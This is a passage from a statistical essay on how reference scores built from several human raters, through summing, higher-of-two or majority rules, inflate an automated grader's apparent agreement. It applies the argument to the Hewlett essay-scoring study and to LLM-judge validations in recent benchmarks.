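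Suppose instead that the true scores are spread evenly between 3 and 4, with raters giving one of the two neighbouring scores in the same way. Two humans then agree on 67 percent of essays, and a third human matches the higher of their scores on 67 percent as well. A machine that rounds every true score to the nearest whole number matches a single rater on 75 percent of essays and the higher score on 75 percent. If the machine instead learns to give a 4 to every essay with a true score above about 3.29, it matches the higher score on 80 percent. That is nearly 14 percentage points above the human-human baseline. About eight of those points come from the machine's consistency and a little over five from the learned rule.

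These machine figures are upper limits, since real engines don't always give an essay its true score. Their errors can easily cancel the gain from consistency. If a grader has no random error and correlates at $c$ with the true scores, it correlates at $c\sqrt{\rho}$ with one rater. If two raters correlate at 0.75, a perfect grader correlates at 0.87 with either of them. An engine agrees with a rater as well as a second human does once $c$ is also 0.87, which means it captures about three quarters of the variation in true scores.

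Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. A student has good reason to prefer a scorer that gives the same essay the same score every time. But two graders with the same correlation can make different errors. A human's random errors tend to average out over many essays and readers, whereas an engine that undervalues an unusual style will do so every time. *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy* (Haberman, 2019) treats agreement between measures and accuracy of prediction as separate quantities with different proper uses. The Hewlett tables put both in the same row, with agreement for the raters, who scored independently, and prediction accuracy for the engines.

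A summed reference can make a machine look better on one measure and worse on another. In particular, a consistent machine can still have low exact agreement with the reference. For the 3.4 essay, the sum of two scores is 6, 7 or 8, with probabilities of 36, 48 and 16 percent. A machine that always answers 7 predicts the official score as well as possible, but it is right only 48 percent of the time, while two humans agree with each other 52 percent of the time.

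### Raters compared with a score they helped to make

The same algebra gives the size of part-whole inflation, the extra agreement that a rater shows with a reference containing that rater's own score. The covariance of $X_1$ with the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $(1+\rho)/2$, because half of it comes from the rater's agreement with himself. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\frac{(1+\rho)/2}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

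for an average or a sum. For the higher of two, under the same normal assumptions as before, a new calculation gives

$$\frac{(1+\rho)/2}{\sqrt{1-(1-\rho)/\pi}}.$$

If human raters' scores correlate at 0.75, the score of a rater who contributed to the reference correlates with it at 0.94 in one case and 0.91 in the other. For a third human whose score was not used in the reference, the correlations are 0.80 and 0.78. The inflation is about 0.13 in both cases, larger than any other effect on the correlation.

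By the first formula, two raters whose scores were unrelated ($\rho = 0$) would each correlate at 0.71 with their own sum, just enough to pass the 0.70 that testing specialists commonly require. Contributing to the reference also raises exact agreement. In the 3.4 example, a rater who contributed to the higher score matches it 76 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for an outsider.

Being included in the panel's average raises a rater's correlation with it less when the panel is larger. With ten raters who correlate at 0.75 with one another, a member correlates at 0.88 with the panel's average and an outsider at 0.85. Brain-imaging researchers meet the same problem when they estimate how well any model could predict a group's brain activity. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* reports correlations between each person's data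 and the group average, both with and without that person included, and treats the two results as upper and lower bounds. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* left each person in the average and acknowledged that this biased its ceiling upward.

A second pair of raters would provide another baseline. This suits a case where an engine replaces both raters, since the question is then how well one official score predicts another. Two independent averages have a covariance of $\rho$ and a variance of $(1+\rho)/2$ each, so their correlation is

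$$\frac{\rho}{(1+\rho)/2} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which testing specialists have used since 1910 to predict how much lengthening a test raises its reliability. For raters with a reliability of 0.75, it gives a combined reliability of 0.86.

If both pairs use the higher-of-two rule, a similar calculation gives $\rho/(1-(1-\rho)/\pi)$, or 0.81. In the 3.4 example, the higher of the second pair's scores matches the higher of the first pair's 54 percent of the time. The state's rule shifts the second pair's result upward, so the human raters get the benefit of the shift without being told to aim high. This partly settles whether the raters in a human baseline should know the rule.

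The next table lists the correlations for raters who correlate at 0.75 with each other. Its last row is for a grader that reproduces true scores exactly.

| What is compared with the reference | One rater | Average or sum of two | Higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third human | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A rater who contributed to the reference | – | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| A second pair, combined by the same rule | – | 0.86 | 0.81 |
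| A perfect grader | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Under either rule, a rater whose scores helped make the reference correlates with it more highly than a perfect grader does. No engine could reasonably be expected to match that rater's correlation.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formula for an average or sum assumes only that the two raters' scores have equal variance. If the grader agrees better with one rater than the other, $m$ is the average of the two correlations. The claim that a third human has $m = \rho$ assumes more, because it treats the third human as interchangeable with the first two. Raters who trained together may share habits that an outsider lacks, which would lower the outsider's $m$, whereas an engine trained on their scores can learn those habits. Uto warns that averaging does not remove biases that raters share, so a ceiling calculated from their agreement can be too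 high.

An agreement figure can depend heavily on which group of raters serves as the reference. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Random error among the crowdworkers doesn't explain this, because their combined ratings were reliable, and a correction for rater noise would not have revealed a problem with either group. The experts, as a panel, predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The formulas above all deal with raters of one kind, so they can't show which kind a machine ought to match. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that, for categorical labels, even the number of raters in the reference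 can determine which of two classifiers looks better.

Short scales can also lower agreement figures. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, took exam scripts scored from 1 to 40 and merged the scores into progressively fewer categories, down to three. Quadratic weighted kappa fell more than any other measure they tried. They also showed that plain kappa depends on how the reference scores are distributed. With 80 percent agreement on a pass-fail decision, kappa was 0.60 when half the essays deserved to pass and 0.49 when four fifths did. A higher-of-two rule changes the distribution of reference scores, so it can change kappa even if the grader is right just as often.

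The normal curve is the weakest assumption for the higher-of-two formulas. On a four-point scale, most pairs of scores are identical and nearly all the rest differ by exactly one point, which is nothing like a normal distribution of gaps. Fortunately the argument needs less than normality. As long as the scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, the variance of the higher score is $\sigma^2 - \delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is one rater's standard deviation, and a grader's correlation with it is

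$$r_{\text{high}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1-(\delta/\sigma)^2}}.$$

The exact cancellation in quadratic weighted kappa also survives, provided the third human's scores have the same mean and spread as the others'.

If two raters' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the raters differ by one point on 30 percent of essays and never by more, their scores correlate at 0.77 and the higher-of-two rule raises the mean by 0.15 points. The normal formula gives a shift of 0.22 points, and it gives a third human's correlation with the higher score as 0.80 instead of the correct 0.78. On scales this short, the normal formula exaggerates both the shift and the gain from reduced noise, and half the observed rate of disagreement is a better measure of the shift.

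Symmetry can also fail, for instance when most students score near the top or bottom of the scale. The gap between raters may then depend on the essay's quality, and the higher-of-two formulas will be off by an amount that can be calculated only from the individual scores.

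## Did the resolved score make the Hewlett machines look as reliable as humans?

On the published correlations, the typical engine did almost exactly as well as the human raters. Across the nine rows of results, the median correlation for the nine engines minus the correlation between H1 and H2 averages −0.001. A third human is the fairer comparison, and the formulas above can predict how closely one would have matched the resolved scores. The median engine falls about 0.03 below that prediction on average. Using the resolved score as the reference therefore made the machines look slightly better, and most of that advantage came from essay sets that Perelman considered unbiased.

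### The rule in sets 3 and 4

Predicting a third human's correlation requires knowing how each state resolved its scores. The written description of sets 3 and 4 left this unclear, but the mean scores already suggested that the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores.

The raters' exact agreement with the resolved score provides a second test. Suppose every resolved score is one of the two raters' own scores. Then both raters match it when they agree with each other, and exactly one of them matches it when they don't. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of essays on which H1 and H2 match the resolved score, and $p_o$ is their exact agreement with each other,

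$$p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_o.$$

The left side is 0.89 + 0.83 = 1.72 in set 3 and 0.87 + 0.89 = 1.76 in set 4. The raters agreed with each other on 72 percent of essays in set 3 and 76 percent in set 4, so both sums match to two decimal places, and almost no resolved scores can have differed from both raters' scores.

A third rater choosing between the two scores on merit would sometimes have picked the lower one, and the mean would then have risen by less than it did. If the resolved score is always the higher of the two and the gap never exceeds a point, the rater with the higher mean should match the resolved score more often, by exactly the difference between the means. In set 3, H1's mean is 0.06 higher than H2's, and H1's match rate is six percentage points higher. In set 4, H2's mean is 0.02 higher than H1's, and H2's match rate is two percentage points higher. Perelman inferred the higher-score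 rule from the training essays, and the test essays show that he was right.

The sums for sets 5 and 6 fall short by 0.03 and 0.02, so adjudicators probably settled the scores of two or three percent of those essays, too few to affect what follows.

### Testing the formulas on the raters

The study also reports each rater's correlation with the resolved score. These correlations are inflated because the raters' own scores went into the resolved score, so they make a poor baseline. But the formulas predict the inflated values too, so they can still be tested against these correlations.

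For the summed sets, the prediction needs only the correlation between the raters. For the higher-of-two sets, the version suited to short scales also needs the observed upward shift and the raters' standard deviation, $\sigma$. Since nearly all the gaps are of one point, the average squared gap is about equal to the share of essays on which the raters disagree, $d$, and so

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{d}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

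In set 3 this is 0.28 / (2 × 0.23) = 0.61, a standard deviation of 0.78 points.

| Set | Rule | Published, H1 | Published, H2 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 | Sum | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 8 | Sum | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Higher of two | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Higher of two | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 | Higher of two | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 6 | Higher of two | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

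The largest prediction error is in set 8, where a third rater decided more than a sixth of the essays, so the resolved score depended less on the first two raters. In the sets where the resolved score was the higher of two ratings, every prediction is within 0.02. The normal-curve formula is slightly worse there, with errors of up to 0.03, so the comparison below uses the short-scale version. A good fit for raters who contributed to the resolved score doesn't prove that the formulas work for an outside rater, but the predictions for the two kinds of rater share most of their assumptions.

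Quadratic weighted kappa would be a less reliable basis for this comparison, because some of the published values look wrong. In set 1, H1 correlates at 0.93 with the resolved score and has almost the same mean. By the formula in the first section, quadratic weighted kappa should also be about 0.93, but the study reports 0.77. Sets 7 and 8 have the same problem, with kappas of about 0.78 and 0.75 beside correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. In sets 3 to 6 the two measures agree, as they should. The calculation must have differed for the summed scores, but it is hard to tell how from the tables.

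### The typical engine and a third human

The next table compares the engines' correlations with the resolved score to those predicted for a third human and for a second pair of raters whose scores the state combines by the same rule. In set 2, H2 serves as an actual third human because the resolved score did not use H2's score.

| Set | H1 with H2 | Third human | Median engine | Best engine | Second pair |
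|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 2A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | – |
| 2B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | – |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The median engine beat the human-human baseline by an average of 0.06 in sets 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. It beat the predicted third human in those sets by an average of only 0.02, so the correction removes about two thirds of its lead. The engine trailed the baseline in sets 2, 3 and 4, and the correction puts it slightly further behind in sets 3 and 4. The normal-curve formula would give a third human slightly higher values (0.80, 0.87, 0.78 and 0.77 in sets 3 to 6), which would remove the engine's lead in set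 6 and leave a lead of 0.03 in set 5.

Summing the raters' scores raises a third human's correlation by 0.05 to 0.07, whereas taking the higher score raises it by only 0.01 or 0.02. The published comparison of correlations is therefore far more misleading in the summed sets, which Perelman did not fault, than in sets 3 to 6, where he directed his objection. The engines appear better than humans in sets 1, 7 and 8 almost entirely because they were compared with a less noisy score.

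The second pair is the harder test, and the relevant one if a state wants an engine to replace both of its raters. The median engine loses to it clearly in the summed sets, by 0.04 to 0.06. The best engine ties with it in set 7 and falls short by 0.02 or 0.03 in the other two. (The predictions for a second pair in sets 3 to 6 are rougher, since they assume that the two pairs' disagreements fall on unrelated essays.)

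Set 5 is the machines' one clear success. The median engine beats even the second pair there, and the result is similar on quadratic weighted kappa, where the engine gets 0.81 and the raters get 0.74 with each other. An ordinary third human should also get about 0.74, and one who knew the higher-of-two rule and raised his scores to match would get about 0.77, so the rule explains less than half of the engine's lead. Essay length accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the engines' scores on this set, and a program may not have needed to understand much of the reading passage to do well.

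### Exact agreement in the summed sets

Exact agreement seems to contradict all this, because the engines look far worse than people on that measure. In set 1 the raters matched each other on 64 percent of essays, while the median engine matched the resolved score on only 44 percent. The figures are 28 and 12 percent in set 7, and 29 and 16 percent in set 8.

But the engines had to hit the exact sum, and a third human would have found that difficult too. Suppose that in set 1 any one essay attracts at most two neighbouring scores. Then among three raters either all three agree or exactly one of the three possible pairs does. If all three agree on a share $a$ of the essays, the average agreement between two raters is

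$$p_o = a + \frac{1-a}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{3p_o - 1}{2}.$$

With $p_o$ at 0.64, $a$ is 0.46. The third rater's doubled score equals the sum of the other two only when all three agree, so a third human would match the resolved score on about 46 percent of essays. The median engine came close to that, matching the resolved score on 44 percent, and the best engine matched it on 47 percent.

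Sets 7 and 8 need a different approximation because raters often differ by several points on those long scales. The gap between one rater's doubled score and the sum of two others has three times the variance of the gap between two raters. If the gaps follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, the chance of an exact match falls by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, to about 16 percent in set 7 and 17 percent in set 8. The engines' deficits of 20, 16 and 13 points in the three sets then shrink to roughly 2, 4 and 1.

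In the summed sets, the mismatched comparison made the engines look better on one measure and much worse on another. After correction, the typical engine was about as good as one additional human rater on both measures.

We can't make such an estimate for the higher-of-two sets without the scores of individual essays, because a third human's agreement with the higher score depends on how the essays' true scores fall between the whole numbers. The median engine led by nine points in set 5 (68 percent against 59) and by one in set 6, and it trailed by three in set 3 and eleven in set 4. In the illustration with evenly spread true scores, a perfectly accurate machine gained nearly 14 points from its consistency and the learned rule together. Those two effects could have produced the nine-point lead in set 5, though a real engine would also have lost some points through its errors.

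### Bennett and Zhang's reading of the tables

In *Validity and Automated Scoring*, Bennett and Zhang (2016) reviewed the same results and concluded that the claim of "virtually identical levels of accuracy" was debatable. They worked for one of the competing vendors, so they had no obvious reason to disparage the technology. They objected that the reference differed between humans and machines and from one prompt to another. They noted that the common practice is to compare the machine with each human rater.

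Their main evidence is a set of tables showing each engine's figure minus the human-human figure. They treated a difference of 0.10 as noticeable, though they admitted this threshold was arbitrary. On quadratic weighted kappa, the human-human figure was higher by at least that much in 18 of the 81 comparisons, and the engine's figure was in only two. Perelman later cited this analysis, along with a 2015 work by Bennett, as showing that the humans were more accurate.

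The subtraction keeps the mismatch that Bennett and Zhang had just criticised, and it distorts their results in both directions. Their table contains 38 differences of at least 0.10 in exact agreement that favour the humans. Twenty-four of these are in sets 1, 7 and 8, where the summed score made exact matches much harder for the engines. On quadratic weighted kappa, both of the large differences that favour the machines are in sets 7 and 8, where the summed score made high values easier to reach. Six of the 18 large differences that favour the humans on that measure come from one engine, MetaMetrics', which measures text complexity and is not trained for a particular prompt.

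Without those entries, most of the evidence against the machines comes from sets 2 and 4, and that evidence is sound. Bennett and Zhang also rightly point out that a one-point error is fairly serious on a four-point scale, yet quadratic weighted kappa gives it very little weight.

The public contest is harder to judge because Kaggle published only one figure for each entrant, an average quadratic weighted kappa across all the prompts. It was 0.814 for the winner and 0.784 for the tenth of the 159 entrants. The raters' own quadratic weighted kappas average 0.75 over the nine rows. This doesn't show that at least ten amateur teams outscored professional raters, because the comparison has the same fault as the vendors' and can't be corrected without figures for each prompt.

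Bennett and Zhang worried more about what the official scores meant. They quote a report about the sixth-placed entrant, a glacier scientist named Martin O'Leary, who found that the number of commas in an essay was a very strong predictor of its score. A program can use that fact to match human raters without judging the writing as they do, or the raters may themselves be responding to something superficial. Bennett and Zhang therefore wanted evidence about the human scores before anyone used them as the only standard, such as whether raters follow the rubric and whether a student's score on one essay predicts that student's score on another.

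Powers, Fowles and Boyles found that two raters' scores for the same essay in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test, correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, but scores for two essays by the same person correlated at only 0.55. The two essays had different time limits, which may have lowered the 0.55 correlation. Compared with that drop, a difference of a few hundredths between an engine and a third rater seems unimportant for the student, who is presumably being tested on writing in general.

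### Essay set 2 as a control

In set 2 alone, the study compared both the engines and the second human rater with the same score, the first rater's. In row 2A, on ideas and style, the second rater's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.80 and the engines' ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. In row 2B, on grammar and spelling, the second rater's was 0.76 and the engines' ranged from 0.55 to 0.69.

Perelman wrote that the human rater beat every engine on every measure, except that one engine had a higher correlation. That exception seems to come from a misprint. One of his tables gives the second rater's correlation in 2A as 0.73, just under the best engine's 0.74, but another table and his 2017 report both give 0.80. If 0.80 is correct, the human rater beat every engine on every measure.

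The formulas don't imply that the machines would have lost in every set under a fair comparison. If the state had summed the two raters' scores in set 2, the median engine's correlation in 2A would have risen from 0.71 to about 0.75, still well below the 0.80 between the raters. The engines would have lost in set 2 even with a favourable reference, so their defeat there can't show how much the reference helped them in other sets.

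Raters also agreed better in set 2 than in the other writing sets, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 in sets 1, 7 and 8. The engines seem to have been worse at the task itself. After correction for noise in the reference, the median engine's correlation with true scores is about 0.79 in 2A and 0.87 in set 1. Perhaps this argumentative prompt was hard for software, or the six-point and four-point scales gave trained raters little room to differ.

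The gap has other possible explanations. Perelman calls the second rater a "read-behind" reader, and if that reader could see the first score, the agreement between the two raters would be too high. The organisers had removed the paragraph breaks, which matter for judging organisation. Students wrote the essays for six of the eight sets by hand, as Bennett and Zhang note, and someone then typed them up. If set 2 was one of those, transcription errors could have hurt the engines' performance on 2B in particular. Because 2A and 2B are two ratings of the same essays, they amount to less than two separate tests.

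Other research shows that an engine can agree with a single human rater as closely as two humans agree with each other. In 2012 Ramineni and colleagues compared e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's engine, with single human raters on GRE essays. According to Bennett and Zhang's summary, e-rater correlated with one rater at 0.79 on essays that discuss an issue, while two humans correlated at 0.74. Exact agreement was 59 percent for both. On essays that analyse an argument, the correlation was 0.78 for both, but exact agreement was 53 percent for e-rater and 58 percent for the humans. These figures are averages over more than a hundred prompts of each kind. The engine had no advantage from a resolved score in this study, although it still benefited from scoring consistently.

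### Could the results be luck?

Perelman's objection about 405 untested comparisons matters more after the correction, because the remaining leads are so small. A correlation of $r$ in a sample of $n$ essays has a standard error of roughly

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error of a correlation of 0.75 is 0.018 with 601 essays, the largest test set, and 0.025 with 304, the smallest. The median engine's corrected leads in sets 1, 6, 7 and 8 are all about 0.02 or less and could easily be due to chance. Its lead in set 5 is about 0.04, which is borderline. Its deficits in sets 2, 3 and 4 range from 0.06 to 0.10, which is too large to be due to chance.

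The number 405 is misleading because all nine engines in a row are compared with the same human-human baseline, which is itself an estimate from a few hundred essays. If that estimate is 0.02 too low, all nine engines look better at once. There are only nine baselines, so agreement among many engines within a row adds little evidence about how the machines compare with people.

The best engine's results are less likely to be luck than the dice analogy suggests. In Bennett and Zhang's table of quadratic weighted kappa, engine 5 comes first or ties for first in eight of the nine rows. If the nine engines were equally good and differed only by chance, first place would tend to change from row to row, so engine 5 was almost certainly better than the others. On the correlation, the best engine in each row scores higher than the predicted third human in five rows, by 0.04 to 0.07, and lower in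 the other four. Chance may have added a little to those leads, as it does whenever someone picks the top result, but it can't account for the whole pattern.

Perelman also counted how often the engines fell below 0.70, which testing specialists treat as a minimum. On quadratic weighted kappa, 28 of the 81 machine figures were below it, compared with only one of the nine human-human figures, the 0.61 in set 8. A fixed threshold has the same weakness as the human-human baseline. A third rater in set 8 would correlate at about 0.68 with a summed score, so most of the shortfall from 0.70 would disappear with no improvement in the rater's judgment.

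### The short-answer contest

Later in 2012 the Hewlett Foundation paid for a second competition, on short answers. Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Launches Prize for Short Answer Scoring* described it as the harder challenge, with another $100,000 in prizes and responses of under 150 words. The actual answers averaged only 22 to 58 words, according to the Joint Education Oversight Committee. Three states supplied 25,683 answers to ten prompts.

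Shermis reported in *Contrasting State-of-the-Art in the Machine Scoring of Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2015) that the machines failed to match the human raters on any of the agreement measures. This result doesn't depend much on how the states made their official scores, because a single rater's score, as in set 2, would have given a like-for-like comparison, and a sum or the higher of two scores would have made it easier for an engine to beat the human-human correlation.

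Accounts differ on who competed. The abstract of Shermis's article mentions public competitors and commercial vendors, while the Joint Education Oversight Committee says that the vendors stayed away to protect their code. If the committee is right, the contest provides little evidence about the nine engines from the first competition. The winner was an undergraduate studying data science at the University of New Orleans.

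In line with the results, Shermis told the two consortia of states that short-answer scoring needed "significant additional development" before they could use it operationally. He thought short answers were harder to score because a program had less text from which to judge whether the content was right. That may also explain some of the first competition's results. Sets 3 to 6 tested reading too, but with answers of around 100 to 170 words, and the engines matched or beat a third human on only two of the four.

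## Does the same distortion arise when language models are checked against majority labels?

Many benchmarks for language models ask for open-ended answers, which no simple program can mark. Their developers often use an LLM judge instead, and then have to show that it marks roughly as a person would. They usually run something like a small Hewlett study, in which people label a sample of answers and the developers report how often the judge agrees with the labels. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions. Their judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, is given a question, a reference answer and an agent's answer, and replies yes or no. To validate the judge, they collected human labels for 300 answers.

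One person's labels contain slips, so developers often have two or three people label the sample and merge their labels into one. Many take the majority label. Others call in a third annotator only when the first two disagree, which on a yes-or-no question produces the same label as a majority of three. The developers then compare the judge with a label that is less noisy than any one person's, but the human-human baseline, if they report one, still comes from pairs of individuals. Taking the majority label on yes-or-no questions therefore has roughly the same effect as adding two scores did for essays.

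### A majority of three

Suppose three people label a set of answers, each is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745.$$

Their majority is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.939.$$

A judge that is also right 85 percent of the time matches the majority with probability

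$$0.85 \times 0.939 + 0.15 \times 0.061 = 0.807.$$

The judge is as accurate as one human, yet it agrees with the majority six percentage points more often than two humans agree with each other. A judge that is right only 78 percent of the time matches the majority about 74.5 percent of the time, so it appears as accurate as a human even though it makes nearly 50 percent more errors.

| Grader | Right | Matches one human | Matches the majority |
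|---|---|---|---|
| Human outside the panel | 85% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| Human on the panel | 85% | – | 87.3% |
| Weaker judge | 78% | 69.5% | 74.5% |

The second row shows part-whole inflation again. The gap between the baseline and the outsider widens slowly as the panel grows. With five labellers, an outside human matches the majority 83.1 percent of the time. However large the panel, that figure cannot exceed 85 percent, which is how often the outsider is right.

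The same reasoning gives a rule for kappa. If the two labels are equally common and the errors are independent, the kappa between two graders who are right with probabilities $a$ and $q$ is $(2a-1)(2q-1)$. Replacing one human by a majority of three then multiplies the judge's kappa by

$$\frac{3-\rho}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is now the kappa between two humans. In the example $\rho$ is 0.49, so the factor is 1.255 and a kappa of 0.49 becomes 0.61. When humans agree almost perfectly the factor is close to 1, and the choice of reference hardly matters.

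The result depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that everyone labels 70 percent of the answers correctly and picks a label at random for the other 30 percent, which are toss-ups. Each person is right 85 percent of the time on average. But the majority of three random labels is itself random, so two humans agree on 85 percent of answers and an outsider matches the majority on 85 percent too. A majority label helps a grader only where the individual humans lean towards the same answer. The size of the effect in practice therefore has to be measured.

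### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured this distortion directly. They took 14 published political-science studies that had sorted texts into categories, chose one yes-or-no question from each, and drew 100 texts per study. The questions included whether a campaign message attacks the opponent and whether a speech in parliament is emotive. Thirteen language models and three human coders then answered from the same written instructions. The coders were the three authors, all doctoral students, and they did not discuss difficult cases.

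They report agreement as Krippendorff's $\alpha$, a chance-corrected measure that works for any number of coders:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

With two coders and a reasonable number of texts, $\alpha$ is close to kappa. It can be low even if coders nearly always agree. In one study, pairs of coders judged whether diplomats' recollections concerned commerce, and they disagreed on 10 percent of texts. So few texts were about commerce that chance would have produced disagreement on about 16 percent, and $\alpha$ was 0.37.

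When Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the majority label of the three coders instead of with each coder separately, the models' $\alpha$ rose by 0.08 on average, although the texts, the instructions and the models' answers were unchanged. A majority vote of the models also agreed with individual humans better than the average single model did, by 0.07. So the improvement comes from combining labels, whether from humans or models, and is weak evidence of either group's skill.

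The rule for independent errors predicts a somewhat larger gain. It gives roughly 0.11 for the tasks on which humans agreed better and 0.13 for the others when applied to the middle of the models' range. This check is rough because the labels in several tasks were far from evenly split. Toss-up texts would explain why the observed gain was smaller, and the models and the humans did tend to disagree over the same texts.

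The study's main comparison pairs each model with each human coder separately. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, the average $\alpha$ between coders was 0.61. Excluding Mistral-7B, the oldest model, the models' agreement with the coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the average between coders was 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

On the first group of tasks, a middling model was slightly less reliable than a second human, scoring about 0.56 compared with 0.61. Adding the average gain of 0.08 raises the model's score to about 0.64. A researcher who checked that model against majority labels but kept the agreement between single coders as the baseline would have reported that it did better than people.

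In the second group, the models were ahead even without a majority label, so their lead needs another explanation. A consistent grader has an advantage over a human even when the reference is a single person, as in the example of the essay with a true score of 3.4. If two coders agree at 0.28, a grader with no random error could reach about $\sqrt{0.28} = 0.53$ against either of them. The models may have been more consistent than untrained coders with vague instructions.

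The instructions affected how often people agreed. For one task in this group, about advice given to American presidents in Cold War crises, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. A developer who says that a judge "matches human agreement" may be comparing it with a low level of agreement that better instructions would have raised.

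A majority label also hides how little the coders agreed, because three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority. Pairs of coders agreed on 98.7 percent of texts for negative campaigning but only 53.3 percent for emotive speech, slightly worse than chance. Both tasks still yield 100 majority labels, and a later user cannot tell from the labels alone which task had the higher agreement.

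One of their additional checks comes close to a true third-rater comparison. It uses a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, in which each event has a single original label from 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, while the three coders averaged 0.46. Neither the models nor the coders helped make those labels, so their scores are comparable, and the models clearly did better. However, the coders had no training in the detailed 12-category scheme, and a trained team would probably have come closer. On another dataset, where six experts had sorted sentences from British party manifestos, the same two models agreed with the individual experts at about 0.44, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.45.

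### What recent papers compare

Developers of new benchmarks in 2026 compare AI judges with humans in different ways, and some make no comparison. In the validation of AMA-Bench, at least two people labelled each answer and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 92.67 percent of the 300 answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.83. Zhao and colleagues call this reliable alignment with human judgment, but they give no comparable figure for the human labellers.

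Whether the judge is better or worse than a person depends on the missing figure for how often the annotators agreed with each other. If they agreed on 90 percent of answers, the same independent-error calculation implies that an outside human would match the final label on 94.0 percent, which makes the judge slightly worse than a person. If they agreed on 85 percent, the outsider would match 90.2 percent, and the judge is slightly better. The annotators' first labels would be enough to tell which case is true. The judge also rejected 15 answers that the humans accepted and accepted 7 that they rejected, so it scored the agents about three points too low.

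Sometimes the human baseline is only implied. *SLR-EVAL* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents find the flaws in design proposals for large open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. The scoring rubric comes from the public review that followed each proposal, and LLM judges decide which of its points an agent has covered. A score of 1 means a full match with the reviewers' collective judgment. The best agent scored 0.447, which Hamblin and colleagues take as evidence of a large gap between agents and human experts.

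This reference puts the machines at a disadvantage, much as the summed scores did for exact agreement in the Hewlett study. An average review had 94 comments from 15 people. One maintainer reading the first draft alone would surely miss many of the points that 15 people together found over several rounds. The right human comparison for 0.447 is that maintainer's score, which could be well below 1.

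*Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026) checks an LLM judge against a reference that takes the lower of two human labels, the reverse of taking the higher of two scores. The paper's system uses language models to repair descriptions of biological pathways into which the researchers have inserted errors, and the judge decides whether each error is still there. Two biologists independently labelled a sample, using the judge's prompt as their instructions. The combined label is 1 ("present") if both of them flagged the error and 0 ("absent") otherwise.

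Dobrowolska and colleagues describe the rule as conservative. It is conservative about declaring errors, but it favors a judge that overlooks borderline errors, because such a judge will match the combined label more often than a careful one. This effect appears in the published figures for 20 repaired pathways. The two biologists had an $\alpha$ of 0.90 with each other, which on 20 items must mean a single disagreement. The judge agreed perfectly with the second biologist (1.00) and scored 0.90 against both the first biologist and the combined label. So the second biologist and the judge must both have flagged an error that the first did not, and the judge's answer then counted as wrong under the rule.

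In a second check, on 27 steps from five pathways, the biologists labelled whether a description got four aspects of each step right. The same rule counted an aspect as right only if both biologists accepted it, so the combined label leaned towards the stricter view. Averaged over the four aspects, the judge's $\alpha$ was 0.51 against the individual biologists and 0.52 against the combined label. This fits the earlier result that the shift and the reduced noise cancel out in quadratic weighted kappa, which is the same as plain kappa when there are only two possible labels.

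The judge did much worse here than a second biologist. On the molecules going into a reaction, the biologists agreed with each other at 0.93, while the judge agreed with them at only 0.41 and 0.49, a difference too large for any choice of reference to hide. Dobrowolska and colleagues traced it partly to different conventions. For example, when the source named a protein family, the judge rejected a specific protein from that family, while the biologists accepted it as a fair example.

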